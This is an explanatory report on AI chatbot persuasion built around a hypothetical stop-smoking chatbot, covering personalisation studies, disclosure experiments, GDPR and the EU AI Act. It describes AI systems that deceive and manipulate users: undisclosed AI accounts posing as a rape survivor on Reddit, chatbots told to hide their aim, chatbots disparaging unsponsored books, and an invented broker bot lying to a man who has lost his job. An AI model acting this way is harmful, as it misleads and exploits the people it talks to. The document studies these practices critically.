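In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 given this information than with a human without it.

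*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) treats that whole figure as the gain from personalisation, but the comparison also replaces a human with a machine. The increase over GPT-4 without personal information was 48.7% (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error that had made this difference look statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not establish whether personal information helped GPT-4.

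Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants in their 2025 study to measure a small effect. They tried three methods:

- adding the user's initial opinion, and her explanation of it, to the model's instruction
- training the model on conversations that came with these details and nine facts about each user
- having a second model use the same information to pick the most promising of several draft replies

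On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the chatbots' total effect, and no method added more than one point.

Tailoring looks more effective when studies measure it by how people rate messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements for particular personalities, such as an iPhone advertisement for an enthusiastic extravert. Extraverts and people open to new experiences tended to prefer the advertisements that matched their personality. For messages about exercising more, the closest topic to smoking, the effect was small and not statistically significant. In a preregistered test, each person saw only one version of a message. Matching again improved the ratings, but it had no detectable effect on what people said they would pay for the phone or donate to a politician.

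Evidence that different strategies suit different personalities is thinner. Wang and colleagues looked for such links among 252 people whom others had tried to persuade to donate. Emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extraverts. Personal questions were associated with more donations among neurotic (anxiety-prone) people and fewer among people who value authority. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so the links may not be causal. Ten strategies and five personality traits also give 50 combinations, and two or three of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results. Al Anaissy and colleagues cite them as showing that personalised strategies persuade better, but Wang's study never tested a personalised persuader.

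In the experiment closest to the smoking case, reported in *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012), 73 people received text messages meant to reduce their snacking. Snacking fell more when the messages used the strategies each person was most susceptible to than when the strategies were random or deliberately mismatched. This is encouraging for a health service, but the trial was small.

A chatbot can also let users choose how it tries to persuade them. Maurits Kaptein and colleagues tested this in *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011), using appeals to authority and to what other people do. According to Al Anaissy and colleagues, people complied more when they picked the strategy themselves than when software predicted it from their behaviour or personality. A preferred strategy also worked better alone than with one the user did not prefer. In *Combining multiple influence strategies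 to increase consumer compliance* (2013), Kaptein and Duplinsky again found no benefit from combining the two appeals, though one of their three studies had only 44 students.

The stop-smoking chatbot could therefore ask whether the smoker would rather see the medical evidence or hear how other people quit. Al Anaissy and colleagues suggest that offering a choice works because people feel committed to what they choose. The chatbot should let her switch at any time, and should never try to get her to agree by reminding her that she chose the approach.

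### Why the results disagree

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that part of the disagreement comes from the word "personalisation" itself. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024, later updated) counts Costello and colleagues' conspiracy dialogues as a success for personalisation. But the chatbot in those dialogues answered evidence the user had just typed, and the control group chatted about something unrelated, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tailoring added.

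The benefit of tailoring also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the model without a profile could still respond to everything the user wrote, so a profile had little left to add. An advertisement cannot respond to its reader, so tailoring it to a good guess about them may help more.

Some studies also compare matching messages with mismatched ones rather than generic ones, which can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared personalised donation appeals with both. Mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals did better than generic ones in only one. A chatbot that misjudges a smoker's personality could therefore persuade her less than one that doesn't tailor its arguments.

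Some of the remaining gap comes from the use of ratings, since people can rate an advertisement highly without changing their minds or spending more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found an advantage for political advertisements that matched readers' personalities, but it also relied on ratings.

Noels and colleagues suspect that the results are weak only because researchers have not yet learned to personalise well. That may be true, and a method that reliably found people's weaknesses would be more worrying than anything tested so far. For now, their survey gives a health service little reason to build user profiles. In one experiment it describes, tests with simulated users suggested that personalised chatbots would improve people's environmental habits, but real users changed no more with those chatbots than with unpersonalised ones.

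### Data protection for the stop-smoking chatbot

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when the chatbot handles information about an identifiable person, including a guess about her. The European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025, so a designer should check the current text. A public health service in the EU could work through the main rules in this order:

1. Decide what the chatbot needs. Data minimisation means processing only what is necessary for a stated purpose. To answer a worry about weight, the chatbot needs to know the worry, but not the smoker's name, date of birth or personality score. If the service keeps transcripts for safety checks, it needs to state that purpose and set a date for deleting them.
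2. Find a lawful basis under Article 6. A public service can often rely on a task that the law gives it, such as helping people to stop smoking. A private company would more often need the user's consent, or a legitimate interest that her own interests and rights do not override.
3. Meet the extra condition for health data. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. A heart condition or a pregnancy clearly counts as health data, and the service should treat dependence on tobacco the same way. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, for which the smoker must expressly agree to a statement of which data the service will use and why. Typing "I smoke twenty a day" is not explicit consent. Another exception covers health care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, and may fit if clinicians run the chatbot.
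4. Check for profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as someone's health, preferences or behaviour. Hadoux and Hunter's cycling chatbot did this when it predicted users' concerns from a personality test. The GDPR allows profiling, but the earlier steps apply to the predictions as well as to the data behind them. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing which argument to send probably has no such effect, but refusing someone treatment could.
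5. Let the smoker object. If the service relies on its public task, she can object for reasons to do with her own situation, and the service must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If it relies on consent, she can withdraw that at any time, as easily as she gave it.

The service will probably also have to write a data protection impact assessment before launch, because it would handle health data on a large scale.

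In the sponsored variant, passing a smoker's details to the gum maker would need separate consent because it serves a separate purpose, and she should be able to refuse without losing access to the chatbot. If the company used her data for direct marketing, she could object without giving a reason and it would have to stop. Even a record that she asked about gum may be sensitive. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data.

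The experiments also matter to the legal analysis. If a profile adds less than a point to the effect of an ordinary conversation, the service will struggle to argue that it needs a personality score, because it can ask the smoker what worries her most about quitting.

### Discrimination

Al Anaissy and colleagues argue that a chatbot risks discriminating if it adapts its method of persuasion to users' gender, racial origin or religion. They say that adapting to age or education could help people understand the chatbot. This distinction is a reasonable default, because a chatbot that appealed to family duty whenever a user had a South Asian name would be acting on a stereotype.

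Suppose a smoker writes that she is fasting for Ramadan, does not smoke between dawn and sunset, and wants help getting through the evenings. Ignoring her religion would make the advice worse. The chatbot can take the fast into account because she brought it up herself and asked for help with it. It can point out that she already goes many hours a day without a cigarette, and ask whether she considers a nicotine patch compatible with her fast. It should not guess a user's religion from her name and tell her that her faith requires her to quit.

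Tailoring arguments to a user's education can also deprive her of useful information. A chatbot might infer from spelling mistakes that a user left school early. Shorter sentences may well help her, but if the chatbot also leaves out prescription medicines because they take longer to explain, she gets worse advice than someone who spells well. Her mistakes may also come from dyslexia or from writing in a second language, so the shortcut could disadvantage disabled people and immigrants. Tailoring by age is no safer, because EU law also prohibits many forms of age discrimination.

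Limiting what tailoring may change is therefore better than listing permitted characteristics. The chatbot may change its wording, examples and order of topics. It should keep the facts, the treatments on offer and the amount of pressure the same, unless there is a medical reason, such as pregnancy, to change the advice. It can also offer every user a plainer version instead of guessing who wants one.

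### Children and people in distress

Al Anaissy and colleagues list chatting with children or "mentally disabled people" among the ways a chatbot can manipulate. Taken literally, that would deny help to an adult with a learning disability who wants to stop smoking and could follow a clear explanation. A better safeguard is for the chatbot to stop seeking agreement from anyone who does not seem to understand what they are agreeing to, and to offer them a person to talk to.

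A chatbot can use what it learns about a user to protect or exploit her. If a smoker mentions that she is lonely, the chatbot could offer her a call with an adviser, or it could present itself as a friend she would disappoint by smoking. The service needs a firm rule that the chatbot may reduce pressure on a user who shows signs of vulnerability, but never increase it because of those signs. The EU's AI Act bans some forms of exploiting vulnerability, and some American states have their own rules on chatbots and minors.

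Giving a chatbot memory of past chats requires particular care when users are lonely. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which an AI's access to past chats made people see it more as a friend than as a tool. A smoker may find it harder to say no to a chatbot they see as a friend.

The chatbot can start to identify children by asking users whether they are 18 or over, which requires no date of birth. Some children will lie, so it should ask again if someone mentions a school year, a teacher or parents who must not find out. These clues are unreliable because adult smokers who teach or have children may also mention school. Checking everyone's identity documents would be more reliable, but it would mean collecting a lot of data and would put off adults who want to stay anonymous.

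If a smoker is fifteen, the chatbot should stop trying to persuade her and stop recommending nicotine gum, but it should still help by giving her plain facts and offering an adviser who works with young people. When an online service relies on consent to process personal data, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though countries can lower that limit to as low as 13. Its preamble adds that parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child, so the service need not make her tell her parents before it helps her.

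Keywords are a poor way to spot a crisis. A filter that searches for "kill" would flag "I'd kill for a cigarette" and miss "they'd all be better off without me". The chatbot should consider the whole conversation, including hopelessness, talk of being a burden and goodbyes that sound final. Some of these signs will be ambiguous because nicotine withdrawal can make people low and irritable. When in doubt, the chatbot should stop discussing smoking and ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, using words that clinicians have written in advance. The question may prove unnecessary and briefly awkward, but the user could die if the chatbot misses a crisis.

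Wang and colleagues say that users of persuasive chatbots should be able to reach the human team behind the system. Al Anaissy and colleagues add that users must be able to stop at any time, but they leave designers to work out when a person should step in. For the stop-smoking chatbot, the rules could be:

| What the user says or shows | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| She does not want to discuss quitting | stop arguing and leave the service's contact details |
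| She is pregnant, has a heart condition or takes regular medication | support her wish to quit, but leave the choice of treatment to a clinician |
| She seems confused or drunk, or cannot follow the explanation | ask for no decision and offer a call with an adviser |
| She appears to be under 18 | stop persuading, give plain facts and offer a young people's adviser |
| She may be thinking of suicide, or someone may be hurting her | drop the subject of smoking, ask if she is safe and connect her to a person |
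| She has chest pain or trouble breathing | tell her to call the emergency number now |

A user who asks for a human should get one without having to give a reason. If no adviser is on duty, the chatbot should say so immediately. In a crisis, it should give the user the number of a helpline that is open, and it must not promise that someone will call back unless the service has arranged the call.

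## Telling users and obtaining consent

A smoker can turn down a chatbot's arguments, or ask for a human, only if she knows she is talking to one and what it is meant to achieve. The designer therefore has to decide what to tell her before the chatbot starts arguing, and what counts as her consent.

### What consent to persuasion requires

People often persuade each other without asking permission. No one expects a doctor to get a patient's consent before telling them to stop smoking, because the patient can see who is speaking, knows what doctors think of cigarettes and can change the subject. Consent becomes an issue when some of these conditions are missing, as they often are with a chatbot.

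A user's consent is valid only if she knows what the chatbot's makers want her to believe or do, who is paying for the persuasion, and how the chatbot will try to persuade her. She must also be able to decline the persuasion and still get the help she came for. If she accepts, she must be able to leave at any point, because agreeing to hear an argument doesn't oblige her to keep listening.

A user can consent to hear a chatbot's arguments but not to be convinced by them, since nobody can agree in advance to hold a belief. The other limits on the chatbot still apply after she consents. For example, a smoker's agreement to hear the case for quitting doesn't permit the chatbot to give false figures.

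A user who opens a chat window has done little to show that she freely consents to being persuaded or knows that she will be. She may only want the clinic's opening hours. If the chat is the only way to reach the service, she isn't free to refuse it, and a sentence in the terms and conditions won't inform her because she probably won't read it. A page headed "Stop smoking" helps somewhat, because anyone who opens a chat there can guess what it will recommend. But if a maker of nicotine gum is paying for the chatbot, she has much more to find out, because she can't guess that from the page.

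### Persuasion without consent on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that language models had written them. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

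The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers answered that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. After the backlash, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

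People on this forum had asked someone to change their minds, so they knew that replies would try to persuade them. But they had agreed to hear from other people, speaking from their own lives. Someone who gives up a view about sexual violence because an AI posing as a survivor disagrees has relied on an experience that nobody had. Users could not refuse to talk to an AI, or stop, because they didn't know they were talking to one. Telling them afterwards could not fix the lack of consent, because they could no longer refuse a conversation they had already had.

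An AI label would have given these people important information, but it would not have excused the invented life stories or the profiling. The instructions to the model made matters worse by falsely stating that the users had given informed consent.

### The duty to disclose that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act* (2026), the duty does not apply if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context. Some law-enforcement systems are also exempt.

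The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must be clear, accessible and given at the start of the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty falls on the provider, which includes any organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A health service that commissions a chatbot and brands it as its own therefore can't leave the notice to its supplier.

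The European Commission has also written guidelines on how to interpret the article. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, said that they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the article means.

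The guidelines interpret the "obvious" exception narrowly, and the provider has to show that it applies. The provider first identifies the audience, then assesses how well informed and observant its average member is. For a system aimed at the general public, that audience includes elderly people, minors and people with disabilities, according to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*. The law firm William Fry adds in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) that public awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough, because people may still fail to recognise one in a particular conversation. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough on its own, nor is a notice buried in the terms and conditions.

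A service may have to tell users about its AI even when a person sends the replies. Suppose the stop-smoking service lets its advisers send smokers replies drafted by AI. Under the guidelines, as Orrick summarises them, the service must disclose the AI unless a person has properly reviewed the reply and sent it while acting as the smoker's main contact. An adviser who approves drafts without reading them would probably not meet that test.

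Article 50(1) does not require providers to disclose a chatbot's purpose. A provider could comply by displaying "You are chatting with an AI" above a conversation designed to sell gum. EU rules on political advertising require ads to name their sponsor, but they do not govern chatbots.

### What people learn from an AI label

Early research gave some reason to expect that an AI label would weaken persuasion. In 2020 Weiyan Shi and colleagues built a chatbot that asked for charitable donations, using replies from human conversations Wang and colleagues had collected. Shi's team varied whether users believed they were talking to a human or a bot. Al Anaissy and colleagues report that the chatbot persuaded better when people thought it was human.

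That result has not held up well for newer chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the logic of Article 50 on 1,500 British adults in the week before it took effect. Each person discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot for two to six turns. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. They chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study and, as in that study, instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and not reveal its goal.

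Everyone used the same chatbot, which had no information about which disclosure, if any, each person had seen. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds and a banner throughout the chat. A third saw the same card with added text, which stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and that it had been told not to admit this. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions and described its method, and this group's banner repeated the chatbot's aim.

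| Disclosure | People | Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

These shifts compare answers before and after the chat, and every group used a chatbot, so a little of each shift may come from answering the same questions twice. The comparison between groups is still sound. After adjusting for people's starting views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found almost no difference between the AI label and no disclosure (0.06 points), and ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points either way. Also telling people the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). They estimated a reduction on all 60 issues.

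The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI, not because they missed the label. Of those shown it, 97.8% remembered it. In the group with no disclosure, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The polished, fact-filled replies probably made this clear. In the same group, 29.5% remembered a label they were never shown.

People who learned the aim looked harder for flaws in the arguments, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed at some point in the chat, about twice the share in the other groups. They also felt colder towards the chatbot and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not measurably angrier. They didn't rush to leave, and wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure. But the researchers paid them to take part, so the experiment can't show how many people would leave the chat in ordinary use.

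A provider would be unwise to cite the 98% as proof that its chatbot is obviously an AI and needs no label. Regular survey participants are probably more familiar with chatbots than some visitors to a health service's website, and the guidelines require the provider to consider those visitors too. The label also did not make the chatbot less persuasive, so the provider would gain nothing by leaving it off.

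### Labels on sponsored products

A label that revealed a commercial interest had much less effect than the card that revealed the aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested such a label in an experiment where 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

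| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, strong persuasion, no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, strong persuasion, warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, subtle persuasion, no disclosure | 40.7% | 9.5% |

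The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The unlabelled version ran in a January study and the labelled version in a separate February study, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

The researchers measured detection by asking people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. The score is the proportion of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who answered "no" scored zero. The 35.1% is hard to interpret because someone who saw the labels might have answered "no" if she did not regard an open advertisement as bias.

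A later step in the experiment gives better evidence that the labels left something out. People could keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead, then chose again after the researchers explained the whole experiment. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the labelled group, as it did in the two groups that faced persuasion without labels. If the labels had already made the persuasion clear, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group than in the other two.

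Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had accepted in advance that a study might deceive them, and they explained the deception at the end. In its instructions, they told the undisclosed persuasive chatbot that users had consented to being deceived. The Zurich researchers had told their model much the same thing about Reddit users, but those users had not consented.

### Why one disclosure worked better

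The sponsorship labels probably worked less well than the card in the policy experiment, but the two studies can't establish by how much. Strong persuasion led people to choose sponsored books 34.4 percentage points more often than neutral descriptions did. The labels removed 5.7 of those points, or about 17%, but the margin of error includes reductions of up to 15.2 points, or 44%. The card removed roughly half of the effect in the policy experiment, with a margin of error that includes reductions as small as a third, so the two ranges overlap.

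The gap arises partly because people in one experiment could do more with what they were told. Someone who reads that a chatbot will argue for a flat tax and has been instructed to hide this knows which claims to doubt. The book buyers were warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, and they saw a "Sponsored" badge, but the badge only identified a product. It didn't show what the chatbot was doing to the descriptions around it.

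In the book experiment, much of the persuasion came from how the chatbots described the unsponsored books. They added warnings and lukewarm remarks, or wrote only a flat line or two. These two kinds of description predicted people's choices more strongly than anything the chatbots did to praise the sponsored books, although the researchers did not assign them at random. A label on the sponsored book does not reveal either. In a few cases, the chatbots even used the label to promote the book, presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality.

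The decisions also differed. People often have views on tax or immigration and can think of objections when they are on guard, but someone choosing between five unfamiliar novels has little basis for objecting to any of them. All five came from a search that matched her request, so she lost little by taking the sponsored one, and ignoring the label may have been sensible.

Smokers who use the invented chatbot face both kinds of decision. Deciding whether to quit is closer to the policy issues, because smokers have heard the arguments for quitting and know their own objections. Choosing between gum, patches and prescription medicine is closer to choosing a book, because most smokers have no settled view and rely on the descriptions. A "Sponsored" label is therefore likely to protect them least when they are choosing an aid, which is the conversation the gum maker is paying for. The service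 should still disclose the payment, but disclosure can't replace having independent clinicians decide how the chatbot describes each aid.

### When disclosure weakens good advice

A health service that reveals its chatbot's aim may help fewer people if doing so halves the chatbot's effect. If disclosure reduced bookings as much as it reduced shifts in opinion, the ten extra bookings estimated earlier for every 1,000 visitors would fall to five. Some smokers who would otherwise have rung an adviser would carry on smoking, and a few might die as a result.

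Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's disclosure principle allows for this objection. Under it, designers should reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes unless doing so would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Judging by the policy experiment, that exception would apply to nearly every good cause with an effective chatbot, so the principle would rarely require disclosure in such cases.

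Al Anaissy and colleagues hope to avoid this conflict by showing users a graph of the arguments after the chat. They expect this openness to increase trust and so perhaps persuasion. The card in the policy experiment had the opposite effect. People who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against the campaign.

However, users learned from this card that the chatbot had orders to conceal its purpose, and the chatbot then went on concealing it. An honest service would have no such order to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the concealment only together, so nobody knows how much of the loss came from the concealment. They also cite earlier work suggesting that disclosure changes little when people can already see that someone is trying to persuade them. Visitors to a stop-smoking page can usually see this, so they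 would learn less from the card than people who had come to discuss a policy.

The experiment does not show that smokers who already want to quit will welcome a chatbot that announces the same goal. Compared with how each side reacted without the card, people who already favoured the policy did not respond to the card with measurably less anger or counterargument than opponents did.

Older research is more encouraging. In 2011 experiments by Kaptein and colleagues, letting people choose the persuasion strategy made them more compliant. A system has to reveal its strategies to offer that choice, so being open about them need not make persuasion fail, although a modern chatbot might give different results.

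Some loss will probably remain, and the service should accept it. Part of the extra persuasion without disclosure comes from people who would have questioned the arguments had they known the aim. Their agreement depends on the service deliberately withholding that aim. Some of this questioning is harmful, since a suspicious smoker may reject a true statement about her lungs. But the service can recover the five bookings without hiding anything, by making the appointment easier to book or bringing more smokers to the page. If smokers found out later that their health service had concealed its aim, they might also stop believing it about vaccines or screening.

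The argument for secrecy is even weaker in the sponsored variant, because some of the persuasion that disclosure would prevent is persuasion to buy the sponsor's gum. Secrecy might be defensible in an emergency, when a few words could save a life and there is no time to show a disclosure card, but persuading someone to give up cigarettes is not that kind of emergency.

### A disclosure card for the stop-smoking chatbot

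The health service could show this card before the first message:

> You are about to chat with an AI, not a person.
>
> Your health service runs this chatbot to persuade people to stop smoking. It will give you reasons to quit, answer your objections and suggest ways to do it. It can make mistakes.
>
> You can say no, change the subject or leave at any time. This will not affect your care.
>
> What would you like to do?
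>
> - Hear the case for quitting
> - Ask questions without being persuaded
> - Talk to a person
> - Close the chat

The sponsored variant needs another paragraph, placed directly above the choices:

> [Company] pays for this chatbot and earns money if you buy its nicotine gum. Patches, prescription medicines or quitting without any aid may suit you better. The chatbot will tell you about these too.

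The opening sentence meets the duty in Article 50(1), provided that screen readers can read it and no link to the chat skips the card. The rest goes beyond that duty. The four choices bring the notice closer to consent, because the smoker has to pick one and can refuse persuasion without losing access to information. The buttons should therefore be the same size, with none selected in advance. If she asks only for answers, the software has to switch to an instruction that doesn't tell the chatbot to persuade her, or her choice has no effect. Agreeing to hear the case for quitting is not consent to the use of her health data, which needs a separate question.

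The card is much shorter than the one in the policy experiment, which showed people the chatbot's instructions word for word. Only 79.1% of those people later remembered that the card had revealed the chatbot's aim, even though they had to stay on the page for ten seconds. The service should link to the chatbot's full instructions and keep a line such as "AI chatbot: here to persuade you to stop smoking" above the conversation.

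In the sponsored variant, the chatbot should mention the payment again when gum first comes up, because a smoker may have forgotten the card by then. The sponsor's name should appear in plain type without a logo. Otherwise the disclosure could also serve as an advertisement, and a smoker might think the health service endorses the company. The chatbot must never describe the payment as a sign that the gum is good.

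A card is also unreliable if the people who write it are dishonest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the deployer reports, and they want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Someone other than the card's author should compare it with the chatbot's instruction and the sponsor's contract whenever any of the three changes. If the service adds a new aim, such as recruiting smokers for a research trial, the smoker's earlier choice does not cover it and the chatbot has to ask her again.

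## What EU law forbids and requires

A chatbot can break EU law even if it tells users that it is an AI and states its aim. The AI Act bans some manipulative systems, and consumer law covers much of the commercial persuasion outside that ban.

The relevant bans are in Article 5(1) of the AI Act and have applied since 2 February 2025. Point (a) covers manipulation and deception, and point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets both points, though they do not bind the courts. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far authorities may fine its public bodies, so a public health service may face a lower fine than a private company. The Commission wants the bans interpreted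 narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

Both providers and deployers can break these rules. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must take reasonable measures against foreseeable manipulation, and a health service that builds on the model must not bypass those measures.

### When manipulation is illegal

Point (a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
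2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Any chatbot in use meets the first condition, so disputes will be about the other three.

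Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice. A text chatbot has few chances to do this, although the European Commission also counts drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. A purposefully manipulative technique aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or psychological weakness. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. A chatbot that openly used guilt, as Mike did with Janice, could therefore meet the second condition, but it would not if the law had adopted the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

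The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission's examples include a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they lead to better ratings. The ban does not cover a system if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The Commission makes some allowance for language models that invent facts by accident, if the provider warns users and builds in safeguards. But it limits this allowance to systems that are neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts, such as health, education and elections. A health service therefore can't count on the allowance if its chatbot invents a success rate for nicotine gum.

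The third condition requires that the chatbot impair a user's decision, not merely change it. If a trial found that a chatbot raised bookings by 10 percentage points, a regulator would still need evidence that users misunderstood something important or could not resist the pressure, because honest persuasion also changes decisions. The European Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. True statements can also impair such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts people's choices.

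A regulator would normally consider the chatbot's effect on the average member of the group it addresses. If the chatbot adapts its manipulation to each user, the regulator can consider the effect on a particular person instead. The regulator can also act before anyone has changed their behaviour, if the evidence shows that the system can distort behaviour.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission says to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects build up. A bruise or temporary discomfort would usually not count as significant. The provider or deployer must also have been able to foresee the harm, so both parties have a reason to test for it and to record what they did to prevent it.

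### Exploiting vulnerable users

Point (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it has no separate test of whether the person's decision was impaired. The European Commission explains that people with these vulnerabilities are already less able to make an informed decision or protect themselves.

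Extreme poverty counts as a specific economic situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it, but a chatbot that exploited it could still break point (a). Addiction is not listed either. Some addicted people have a disability in the legal sense, but an otherwise healthy smoker probably does not. If a chatbot exploited her craving to sell her something harmful, a regulator would therefore do better to rely on point (a).

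A system does not exploit people merely by working badly for them. For example, the Commission says an application that disabled people cannot use may break accessibility law without breaching point (b). Biased training data can similarly make a system work badly for poorer users. But a provider may breach point (b) if it knows that its system discriminates unlawfully and that serious harm is likely to follow, and does nothing.

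### Where lawful persuasion ends

The European Commission accepts that persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, and that ordinary advertising is not inherently manipulative. It expects a lawful persuader to be open about the system's objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and let people weigh it and choose freely. Consent and compliance with other laws, including the GDPR, also count in the persuader's favour.

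A chatbot can fall short of this description without being illegal under Article 5. For example, one that conceals its aim is less open than the Commission would like, but Article 5 bans it only if the other conditions are also met. Designers should therefore use the description as a standard to aim for, and the four conditions to check what the Act bans.

In an example from the guidelines that closely resembles the health service's chatbot, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to live more healthily and give up habits such as smoking. The Commission concludes that this chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. So Article 5 permits a stop-smoking chatbot to use a technique that would fail the openness test set out earlier. Other laws may still forbid the technique, but a service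 that used Article 5 as its only ethical standard could do almost anything to smokers as long as it benefited their health.

The Commission reaches the opposite conclusion about a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If some users could reasonably be expected to follow this advice and have heart attacks, the chatbot is illegal even if its provider intended only to promote health. The stop-smoking service's good purpose therefore doesn't protect it if its chatbot pressures people into something dangerous.

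A third invented chatbot shows a clearer breach. A broker uses it to sell a highly speculative investment. When a man mentions that he has just lost his job, it falsely tells him that the investment has never lost money and that the offer closes tonight. He puts in most of his savings. The table compares the broker's chatbot with the health service's chatbot and with a bad version of the sponsored variant, which hides the gum maker's payment and leaves out treatments that may suit the smoker better.

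| Condition | Health service | Gum maker, payment hidden | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | no, if it argues honestly | probably deceptive | deceptive |
| Impaired decision | no | likely, when she chooses an aid | yes, he does not know the risk |
| Significant harm | unlikely | unlikely for most buyers | likely |
| Result under point (a) | allowed | probably allowed | banned |

The broker's chatbot may also break point (b), because it exploits his unemployment. An honest chatbot could recommend the same investment without breaking either point if it made clear that he might lose everything, but financial regulation would still apply.

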